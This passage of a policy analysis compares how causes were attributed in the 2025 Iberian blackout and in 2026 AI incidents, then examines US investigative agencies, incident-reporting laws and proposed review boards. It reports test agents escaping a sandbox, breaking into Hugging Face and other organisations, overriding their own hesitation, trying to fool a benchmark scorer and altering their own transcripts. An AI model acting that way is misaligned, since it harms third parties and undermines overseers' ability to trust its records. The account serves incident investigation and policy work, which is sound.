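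Others were already going further, or were reported to be. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, said there was no evidence for the moment to confirm sabotage or a cyberattack, but The Diplomat in Spain's heading said she had ruled them out. The same thing happened the next day to a statement by Eduardo Prieto, head of system operation services at the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. On the day of the blackout he had refused to speculate about a cyberattack, according to Monitoreamos' *España necesitará entre 6 y 10 horas para recuperar todo el suministro*. On 29 April he said that, on the analysis "so far", the company could rule out a cybersecurity incident at its own control centre. He called this preliminary, according to Clark and Weise's *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout* (2025). Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause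 of the massive* (2025) reported that the company had "definitively ruled out" a cyberattack as the cause.

Prieto's statement was narrower, covering only Red Eléctrica's own systems. Other companies run the power stations and solar farms, and an intruder could have disconnected those without entering Red Eléctrica's control centre. Red Eléctrica also had a stake in where any attack took place, since an intrusion into its own systems would have embarrassed it and an attack on another company's might have excused it.

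Sánchez did not dispute the company's finding, but he kept every hypothesis open and insisted on an analysis independent of the private operators, according to Barlavento's *Apagão PM espanhol diz que se mantêm abertas todas as hipóteses*. On the same day José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's Audiencia Nacional (2025), which handles terrorism cases, opened a criminal investigation. He wrote that the cause was unknown and that cyberterrorism was one possibility, and cited a 2016 attack that caused a blackout in Ukraine. He gave the police, the national cryptology centre and Red Eléctrica ten days to report, with no extension.

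The government's committee met on 30 April and set up one working group on cybersecurity and another on the operation of the electricity system, according to its report, published by La Moncloa. This resembles the 2003 arrangement, except that a Spanish judge was running a criminal inquiry at the same time. According to Spain in English's *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (2025), the government ruled out a cyberattack on the grid operator in mid-May, but it had not yet ruled out one on the generating companies.

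El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* lists the evidence Judge Calama relied on when he closed the case after several months. The military cyber command had visited five control centres for power stations, and the government's cybersecurity coordination office had made twelve visits to control centres. The national cybersecurity institute had sent eight reports. Police had analysed 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion. None of these bodies found any sign of an attack. The search was more direct than the one in 2003, when the security group examined no computer logs, but visits to a limited number of sites cannot rule out an intrusion elsewhere. Calama concluded that there were absolutely no indications of computer terrorism, and he left any remaining dispute between the companies to administrative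 or civil procedures.

Establishing what had caused the blackout took longer. On 20 March 2026 a panel of 49 experts published its final report through ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's grid operators. Experts from an Austrian and a Hungarian operator, neither affected by the blackout, led the panel. It found that many factors had interacted, including oscillations in the grid, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid cuts in output and generator disconnections in Spain. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another. Generators can help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection could make the problem worse for those still connected. In Ohio in 2003, by contrast, the grid had lacked the reactive power needed to keep voltage up.

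By then the argument was about which companies were at fault. The government's committee had found that the system lacked resources for controlling voltage because of how they had been scheduled and how power stations had responded, although the resources themselves were not scarce. Red Eléctrica (2026) read the European panel's report as clearing it of any responsibility, and emphasised that the panel had not listed its scheduling for that day among the causes. The company blamed incorrect disconnections and generators that controlled voltage less than the rules required. The panel's summary does not attribute the blackout solely to one company's failure.

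Prieto correctly ruled out a cyberattack, but Sánchez was not necessarily wrong to wait. On 29 April the evidence covered only one company's control centre and came from that company. Waiting two weeks for an independent check probably did little harm, although nobody seems to have measured how many people believed in a cyberattack during that time or what they did about it.

### Can anyone estimate these losses in a crisis?

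One objection is that an official on the first evening does not know *p*, let alone how much harm a panic would do. He would have to invent the numbers, and an official with something to hide could choose ones that justified what he already wanted to say. The Spanish government in 2004 could have put the probability that ETA was responsible at 95 per cent, and Egypt could have claimed that frightening tourists would cause an enormous loss.

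This is a good argument against calculating on the night, but a weaker one against the model's main result, which does not require precise numbers. If waiting did twice as much harm as in the example, "not yet known" would still be best between 20 and 82 per cent. If a false "attack" did only half as much harm, the range would be 9 to 82 per cent. An official who can say only that an attack and an accident are both possible is usually inside that range. The result would change if waiting were very harmful, for instance if people needed to know about an attack at once to protect themselves. Even then, the official could tell them what to do without naming a cause.

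Governments can also settle the wording and timing of public statements before an incident. The first statement could say what investigators have checked, who checked it and what they have not yet examined, as Prieto's did before headlines shortened it. It could also give a time for the next update, so that a statement qualified with "so far" does not stand for months, as one did in Egypt. Britain's energy review set deadlines of six weeks for interim findings and the end of June for a final report, and Calama gave his experts ten days. Governments could also require evidence from outside the company or ministry with the most to lose before anyone rules a cause in or out.

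A minister can ignore an agreed text, and has a reason to if he thinks an election or a tourist season is at risk. But he has to depart from it in public, where reporters can ask what evidence justified the change. Writing the text in advance also means people choose the words before they know which answer will suit them.

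## AI incidents of 2026 whose cause was unclear at first

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was or whether people were behind the attack, whereas officials who could not rule out a cyberattack on the Iberian grid could assume that people would have been behind one. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face during a test.

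### What Hugging Face could see

The main attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that someone or something had reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials, the passwords and digital keys that its services use. The company had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

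Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events over a few days from a swarm of short-lived machines. From these records, it correctly concluded that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the campaign from end to end. "Autonomous" here describes how the intruder worked and leaves open whether a person had ordered the attack.

Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Either would mean that someone had misused a model to attack deliberately. In fact, a developer had been testing its own model with the safeguards turned down. Hugging Face did notice that the agent seemed to run on software made for security research, which was a good clue to the real cause, though a criminal could use the same software.

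Misuse was a reasonable guess because the best-known earlier case had involved it. In November 2025 Anthropic, another AI developer, reported that a group had manipulated its Claude Code tool into trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention. The model carried out most of the attack, but people directed it. Anthropic could see the accounts they were using, and banned them one by one during a ten-day investigation. Hugging Face could not see the accounts of whoever was behind its intruder.

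It named no country, company or group, which was fortunate. In August the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the attack would be an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A mistaken accusation against China in mid-July could also have caused one, and the only evidence would have been that a Chinese group had done something similar the year before.

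### How the two companies found the match

OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests three days later.

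The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The company already had some of the information they needed, as the government had the ATF report in 1997, though in this case nobody seems to have withheld it on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The company conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

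On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet had any reason to think OpenAI was anything other than a possible victim.

Two days later an alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own network. Nothing connected this with Hugging Face until 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

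None of these matches was conclusive alone. Agents had found some Hugging Face credentials openly exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them too. The server name might have meant that the same attacker had broken into OpenAI. But all three together were much harder to explain unless both companies were investigating the same agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

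The alert that led to the match concerned activity that was not part of the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate. Hugging Face had the server name in its evidence and might have identified the source from that, but it would still have needed OpenAI's records to confirm it.

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. According to a timeline that Schneier quotes, it used these logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and checked them against its own platform's logs. The customer content that the agents had reached consisted of five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. A thief looking for money or commercial secrets would probably not have chosen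 them.

### What the agents were after

The matching records identified the agents but did not show whether anyone had told them to attack. To find out, investigators needed the agents' instructions and reasoning, which only OpenAI had. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. They spent six days at the company. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, the same day METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

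METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI (2026) had instead written on 21 July that the models were trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, and Hugging Face had inferred the same.

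The difference comes from how ExploitGym works. Each task asks an agent to break into a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks turned out to be impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use could not be exploited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

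Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for a way to fool that check, and some hoped that Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed without the attack.

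The earlier account was more incomplete than wrong. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining in was to learn about the scorer. Others joined to get the solution to a particular task, or credentials and computing resources that the group could share.

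OpenAI's first statement was easy to believe when it named the company's own models, because OpenAI was accepting blame. Its description of their purpose as "a rather narrow testing goal" deserved more caution, because that is about the least alarming motive a developer could report. However, METR could read the agents' reasoning for itself, and its findings broadly support OpenAI's description.

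That evidence has unusual weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, too long for three people to read in six days, so it relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, though Greenblatt estimated that this model accounted for only about 5 per cent of the activity. METR could not question the main model, an internal prototype that OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either.

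The agents had also tampered with some of the records. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that showed a different command from the one that had run. Investigators of TWA Flight 800 at Calverton had argued over who handled the evidence, but none of their records had been written by a suspect. METR saw only small, obvious trials of the technique and no sign that agents had used it to hide the attack, though it could not rule out having missed something subtler. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The case does not depend on those transcripts alone, since Hugging Face's logs separately recorded what happened on its systems.

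OpenAI also corrected its public account as it learned more. It first called the prototype a "pre-release model", then explained on 28 July that it had never meant to release the model. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends such changes because dated corrections, unlike silent ones, preserve a record of what a company knew and when. He notes that OpenAI also said that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. This was true of the Hugging Face attack, but according to the technical report, a different model from the same family as Astra broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

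### Breaches that developers found later

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own tests. It checked 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and found six that had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have gone online. It identified all three incidents the next day, tried to notify the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

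The earliest of the three incidents dated from April (Mexico Business News, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). Two of the organisations had not noticed anything, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. They therefore knew of no intrusion to report, had no reason to ask anyone for records, and might never have found out without the review.

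Google confirmed a test breach of its own in September. On 10 September, Australia's government learned that its Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, had been accessed on 18 June.

| Incident | Days to detection | Days to correct attribution | Days to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | About 2 by Hugging Face, 8 by OpenAI | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic's earliest breach, in April | 84 to 113 | 85 to 114 | 88 to 117 |
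| Medicare portal, 18 June | – | – | 84 |

The ranges for Anthropic are counted from April 30 at the low end and April 1 at the high end. The first two rows show opposite problems. Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly but needed another week and a second company to find out whose it was. At Anthropic, nobody checked the transcripts for about three months. Once the first suspicious ones were found, a full list of incidents took only a day, because anyone reading a developer's transcripts knows whose model produced them.

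These figures cover only incidents that somebody found and disclosed, so they do not show how long such cases usually take. Two of the three developers disclosed theirs after OpenAI did. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Many may have been minor, but breaches that no one has noticed would make the true delays longer.

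### Why misuse, malfunction and autonomous action look alike

An organisation under attack sees commands, stolen credentials and copied files. An agent leaves these traces whether a spy is directing it or it has got out of a badly configured test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face intruder, "human or model", was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its techniques. An experienced human with good automated tools could have used the same ones.

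When Hugging Face sent the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

Investigators need different records to identify each cause. A person's instructions to the agent would reveal misuse. A test's settings might reveal a malfunction if they show that a supposedly closed system was open to the internet. To establish that the agent acted on its own, investigators have to compare its instructions with what it did and, if possible, with the reasons it gave. The agent's operator usually holds all of these records, and the victim has none.

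The cause of the July attack could be established because the operator, OpenAI, was a large company that kept transcripts, recognised its own agents and admitted it. If someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines and deletes the logs, the victim may never learn whether a person ordered the attack. The operator could also claim that the agent had acted alone. OpenAI's statement that "no human directed" the attack would have been much less credible without the transcripts, which let outsiders read the agents' instructions.

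One event can also have more than one of these causes. The OECD's AI incident monitor treats the Anthropic breaches as a malfunction. Its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official views, attributes them to misconfigured test environments. That is fair, since the models had been told to break into mock systems as an exercise and could not have reached real ones if the test environments had been closed off. But no person had authorised Claude to break into real companies, so the breaches were also autonomous actions. A model that checked whether its target was real, and stopped when unsure, might have prevented the harm despite the open connection.

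Anthropic's partner in the tests was an outside firm, Irregular, which might also be to blame. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

OpenAI likewise described the Hugging Face attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. The security failure let the agents out, and the alignment failure explains why they then attacked another company. The 2025 espionage campaign also had mixed causes, since it was plainly misuse but required Claude's safeguards to fail.

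After Flight 587, the NTSB dealt with a similar mixture of causes by naming contributing factors as well as a probable cause. An AI investigator who has to choose a single label may fix only the part that the label covers. Both of these incidents required closing the connection, as the label "misconfiguration" suggests, and changing the model, as "autonomous action" suggests.

### Can an agent act deliberately?

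In the EgyptAir case, investigators inferred from a pilot's movements that he had put the aircraft into a dive, but they never established why. Those investigating the Hugging Face agents had many written reasons for what the agents did, but it was much less clear whether the agents' actions could be called deliberate.

The attack was deliberate if "deliberate" means choosing actions to reach a goal. Agents tried one approach after another, divided up the work and kept the steps that brought them closer to the data.

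Many also acknowledged in their reasoning that they were doing something they shouldn't. "This is arguably unauthorized", one wrote of the attack, but added that it still needed a solution. Another reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission, and paused. A different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. METR found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in, believing that the research would help the group.

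The Claude models in Anthropic's tests differ because all three mistakenly assumed that they were still inside a simulation. Like a locksmith who opens the wrong house because his work order has the wrong address, they acted deliberately but did not intend to break in.

Neither case shows much sign of being deliberate, if "deliberate" means wanting to do harm. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. It was still a break-in, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials regardless of what the agents wanted.

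An agent's written reasoning also may not fully reflect what produces its actions. A safety investigator could read a sentence about authorisation as a sign that the model knew the rule but gave it too little weight and overrode it, or as the sort of sentence a model has learned to write before carrying on, without really applying the rule. The agents' behaviour is consistent with both readings.

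People's intentions matter under the law. Schneier wondered why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American computer-crime statute, and compared the attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. But Robert Morris released his worm on purpose, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Given the warnings in May and June, a prosecutor could more plausibly accuse the company of carelessness than of intending to break into Hugging Face.

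METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask what "motives" drove an agent and how its training produced them, because the remedy may depend on the answer. OpenAI says that cheating by tampering with test systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. It says the model's persistence at tasks it could not solve also contributed. This fits what METR saw in July, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that part of the explanation.

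## Who investigates an AI incident of unknown cause

A public investigator would need legal powers to go further than METR's agreement with OpenAI allowed. Which agency has those powers depends on the cause, but nobody knows the cause when the investigation starts.

If a person misused an AI system, police and cyber security agencies can investigate as they would any other break-in. If the system malfunctioned, the case goes to the agency that regulates the product or industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for a medical device. If the system acted on its own, no American agency clearly leads.

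### The American agencies

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), which President Obama signed that July, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three jobs that agencies do at the same time. According to Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response*, the FBI leads the "threat response", which means finding out who did it. The Department of Homeland Security leads the "asset response", which means helping the victim protect and restore its systems, and now does so through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence.

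This avoids the handoff that caused so much trouble in air crash investigations, since nobody has to decide on the cause before starting work. But none of the three jobs is to find out why an AI system behaved as it did. After an AI system acts on its own, one agency may be looking for a criminal while none is looking for the fault, unlike in 1996, when two agencies wanted the wreckage of TWA Flight 800.

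The FBI also seems reluctant to take such cases. It had not publicly announced any investigation of the AI hacks by 24 September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that the Bureau needed to go after people who created such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That test would exclude the known test breaches. It is also an odd way to choose cases, because investigators usually learn what somebody intended only by investigating.

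The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, explains some of this reluctance. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cyber security unit, said he would not consider charges under the current law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, disagreed, arguing that after several such breaches a company can no longer say it did not know what its agents might do.

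Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to a recklessness clause in the same law. But the clause covers reckless damage only by someone who entered the computer intentionally, which a prosecutor would still have to prove. Law professors interviewed for The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* thought a civil suit for negligence more likely to succeed, but Hugging Face said in July that it did not plan to sue.

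Two official inquiries into the AI companies became public in September. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed an industry-wide investigation, Reuters reported on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to hand over documents, so it could establish whether a developer's tests were as secure as the developer claimed. Senator Josh Hawley had already opened a congressional investigation. More may follow, because Democrats will control both houses, and their subpoenas, from 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Such inquiries can expose a company's mistakes months later, but neither the FTC nor a congressional committee has a team ready to secure evidence immediately after an incident.

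President Trump's two initiatives don't fill that role either. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, not enforceable by law, that commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Five days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new Super Intelligence* (2026) reported. The force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Its charter also includes the question of whether the law should require developers to notify the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force has 120 days to report, until about the beginning of February 2027. It may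 recommend a lead agency for AI incidents, but its own job is to coordinate policy.

If the suspect is abroad, a government may need to ask another government what it knows. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had announced on 25 September a channel with China for AI incidents. If the channel had existed in July and Hugging Face's intruder had appeared to be Chinese, American officials could have asked Beijing before accusing anyone. They would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer, because a message channel gives neither side access to the other's records.

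### Who has to report, and when

When a law requires companies to report incidents, the government can at least learn that something has happened. Three such laws cover developers of the most powerful AI models.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police |
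| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

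The EU act has a separate rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help to run a power grid. Their providers must report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. Under the same article, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the act's main duties on high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

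The American triggers are narrow. Nobody died or was injured when agents broke into Hugging Face, and it is debatable whether trying to fool a test's scorer counts as deceiving the developer under California's law. The deadlines also start late, when the developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. Anthropic's earliest breach went unnoticed for about three months, so a 15-day limit would have started only when somebody read the transcripts.

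A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI learned in August that its agents had entered an Australian government portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company told his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

A wider federal reporting duty is coming, but it will apply to the victims of cyber incidents. Under a 2022 law, CISA has written a rule that would require organisations in 16 critical sectors, including healthcare, to report serious incidents within 72 hours. CISA sent the final version for White House review on 1 October, and nobody has to comply until it is published and takes effect, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*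 (2026) expects this in early 2027.

Several bills in Congress would impose duties on developers too. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give them seven days to report dangerous behaviour or security failures to the secretary of commerce, with penalties of up to $2 million per violation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The FRONTIER Act would also require incident reports, but it would override California's and New York's laws on frontier models, as Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to preserve forensic records after an incident, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The duty to preserve records may matter most, because a late report can still help an investigator if the records exist.

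### What investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the possible causes of an incident into three kinds: the system itself, such as what it learned in training; its context, such as an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page; and its "cognition", such as misunderstanding what a user asked for. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the prompts people gave the agent, any outside text it read, its written reasoning, and the actions it planned and took. Despite the cost of storage and the private information in logs, the paper recommends that companies keep complete logs by default, put redacted versions in their reports, and give investigators fuller ones when a case warrants it.

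A full description of an agent also covers more than its model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists its permissions, memory, tool versions and messages to other agents, among other things. Versions matter because a company may update a model the week after an incident, and then nobody can repeat the test on the system that failed.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both the company that deploys an agent and the company that provides a tool should log what the agent does with that tool, because each log shows something different. The Hugging Face case gave another reason to keep both logs. Some of OpenAI's agents had altered their own transcripts, and only records outside their reach could confirm what they had done. If the two logs agree, an investigator can trust both much more.

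None of this helps if the investigator can't get the records, or gets only those the company chooses. The reviews by METR and Redwood Research show how much investigators can learn when a company consents. Their three researchers read the agents' reasoning, which no public agency is known to have done, and corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked. Redwood's separate summary supports METR's findings, but less strongly than a separate investigation would, because the two organisations saw the same material on the same visit. As Johnson points out, the AI companies control the scope, terms and length of such visits. OpenAI had good reason to let the researchers in after a public embarrassment, but a company that expected worse findings could have refused.

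The NTSB depends on companies too, and its party system brings their engineers into the investigation. The difference is that the NTSB decides who takes part and can compel companies to provide evidence.

### A hospital network fails

Suppose the computer network of a large American hospital fails one night. The logs show a login with the credentials of an AI agent, which an outside firm runs to maintain the hospital's computers. The agent uses a model from one of the big developers, and nobody knows who gave it the instructions that led to the failure. A thief may have stolen the credentials, the agent may have botched a routine update, or it may have decided on its own to remove a security barrier that blocked its work.

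| | Who holds the evidence | What federal rules require | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day one | The hospital has the server logs, the maintenance firm has the agent's settings and tool records, and the developer has the prompts and reasoning, if it kept them | Little; the hospital may call the FBI and CISA | A general duty to copy the servers before rebuilding them, or to warn the firm and the developer |
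| Day three | The same three, while the FBI and CISA have whatever the hospital has shared | A report to CISA about now, once its rule is in force | A matching duty on the firm and the developer |
| Day ten | The same, plus anything the FBI has obtained by subpoena or warrant | Perhaps nothing more yet | An agency that can combine all the records if nobody suspects a crime |

On the first day, the hospital's main concern is its patients. Its technicians will want to wipe the servers and restore them from backups, which may destroy the traces that would distinguish a thief from a faulty update. Under the 2016 directive, agencies are supposed to balance the needs of an investigation against a quick return to normal, but the directive doesn't bind the hospital. If FBI agents arrive early, they can use the Stored Communications Act to make online service providers preserve existing records for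 90 days. An AI developer probably counts as such a provider, but the agents must first find out which developer to write to. The developer may also have no prompts to preserve, if the hospital insisted that it keep none to protect patients' privacy.

If CISA's rule were in force, it would require a report by day three. The rule covers incidents that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", and the hospital would have 72 hours to report from when it reasonably believed that one had occurred. A thief would have no lawful authority, but the agent had valid credentials and the hospital's permission to make changes. A cautious hospital would report anyway, but a less cautious one could argue that it did not yet know whether anyone had exceeded their authority, and wait to learn the cause before reporting. According to Poireault (2026), in *US*, once the hospital had reported, the rule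 would require it to keep its records for two years and would allow CISA to issue subpoenas.

By day ten, much depends on whether the FBI suspects a person. If it does, it can get warrants for the firm's and the developer's records, and may then keep them from the engineers who could best interpret them, as it did with some evidence in 1996. If it doesn't, Patel's statement suggests that it would lose interest, and it would have nobody to hand the case to. Other agencies would see only parts of the case. Health privacy rules give the hospital up to 60 days to report a large breach of patients' records, and the privacy regulator would then investigate the breach but not what the agent was doing. If a medical device failed and a patient died, the hospital would have ten working days to tell the FDA, which would study the device. California would still be waiting for the developer's report,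 and might never get one if nobody was hurt.

After a plane crash, the 2000 law at least gives the NTSB priority until the Attorney General decides that there may have been a crime. No rule gives any investigator that priority in the hospital case. Most likely, the hospital's insurer or lawyers would hire a forensic company, which would see only what the maintenance firm and the developer agreed to provide.

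### Proposals for an investigation board

The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, was something like an NTSB for computers. It brought officials and industry experts together to study major cyber incidents. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have put the board into law, with seats for the FBI and the Justice Department. Criminal investigators and technical experts would have worked on one body, as they did on the 2003 blackout task force. The existing board could not compel evidence, and witnesses at a Senate hearing disagreed about whether it should be able to. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council told senators that a subpoena would be useful where companies had a profit motive to protect information, according to The Washington Times (2024). DHS dismissed the board's members in January 2025, before they had finished studying Chinese intrusions into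 American telephone companies.

After the AI hacks of 2026, members of both parties proposed a replacement. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its staff would include malware analysts and forensic experts. It would not assign legal fault. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, it would publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses.

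In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The board it proposes would also find causes without assigning liability, but it would be part of CISA and need a majority vote to open each investigation, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

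Markey's version is closer to the NTSB and better on independence. A board inside CISA would have a conflict of interest whenever CISA had helped respond to an incident or had ignored a warning about it. The NTSB avoids this kind of conflict by being outside the Department of Transportation. The House bill has sponsors from both parties, though, and a board inside an existing agency would be easier to set up.

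Both proposals concentrate on cyber incidents. Either board could probably take the hospital case, since a hospital is critical infrastructure, but a case in which an agent quietly altered prescriptions for a month without breaking into anything might not qualify. The published summaries of the bills also don't specify whether the board or the FBI would examine the servers first if both wanted them. Congress left that question open in aviation for decades, which led to conflict between the FBI and the NTSB during the TWA 800 investigation.

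### The case against a new agency

At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison wanted to know where "existing laws are inadequate" before Congress wrote new ones. He also asked how useful a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, argued that the Hugging Face attack and others like it came from human decisions. He said people had built the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, so the law could require them to take reasonable care and hold them responsible when they didn't. He wanted the FTC to do more with the powers it has.

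There are also practical objections. Few people can read an agent's transcripts expertly, and AI companies pay them far more than a government board could. A board might also make companies less candid. OpenAI and Anthropic both published embarrassing findings in 2026, and their lawyers might have advised them to publish less if a federal investigator had been seeking every document.

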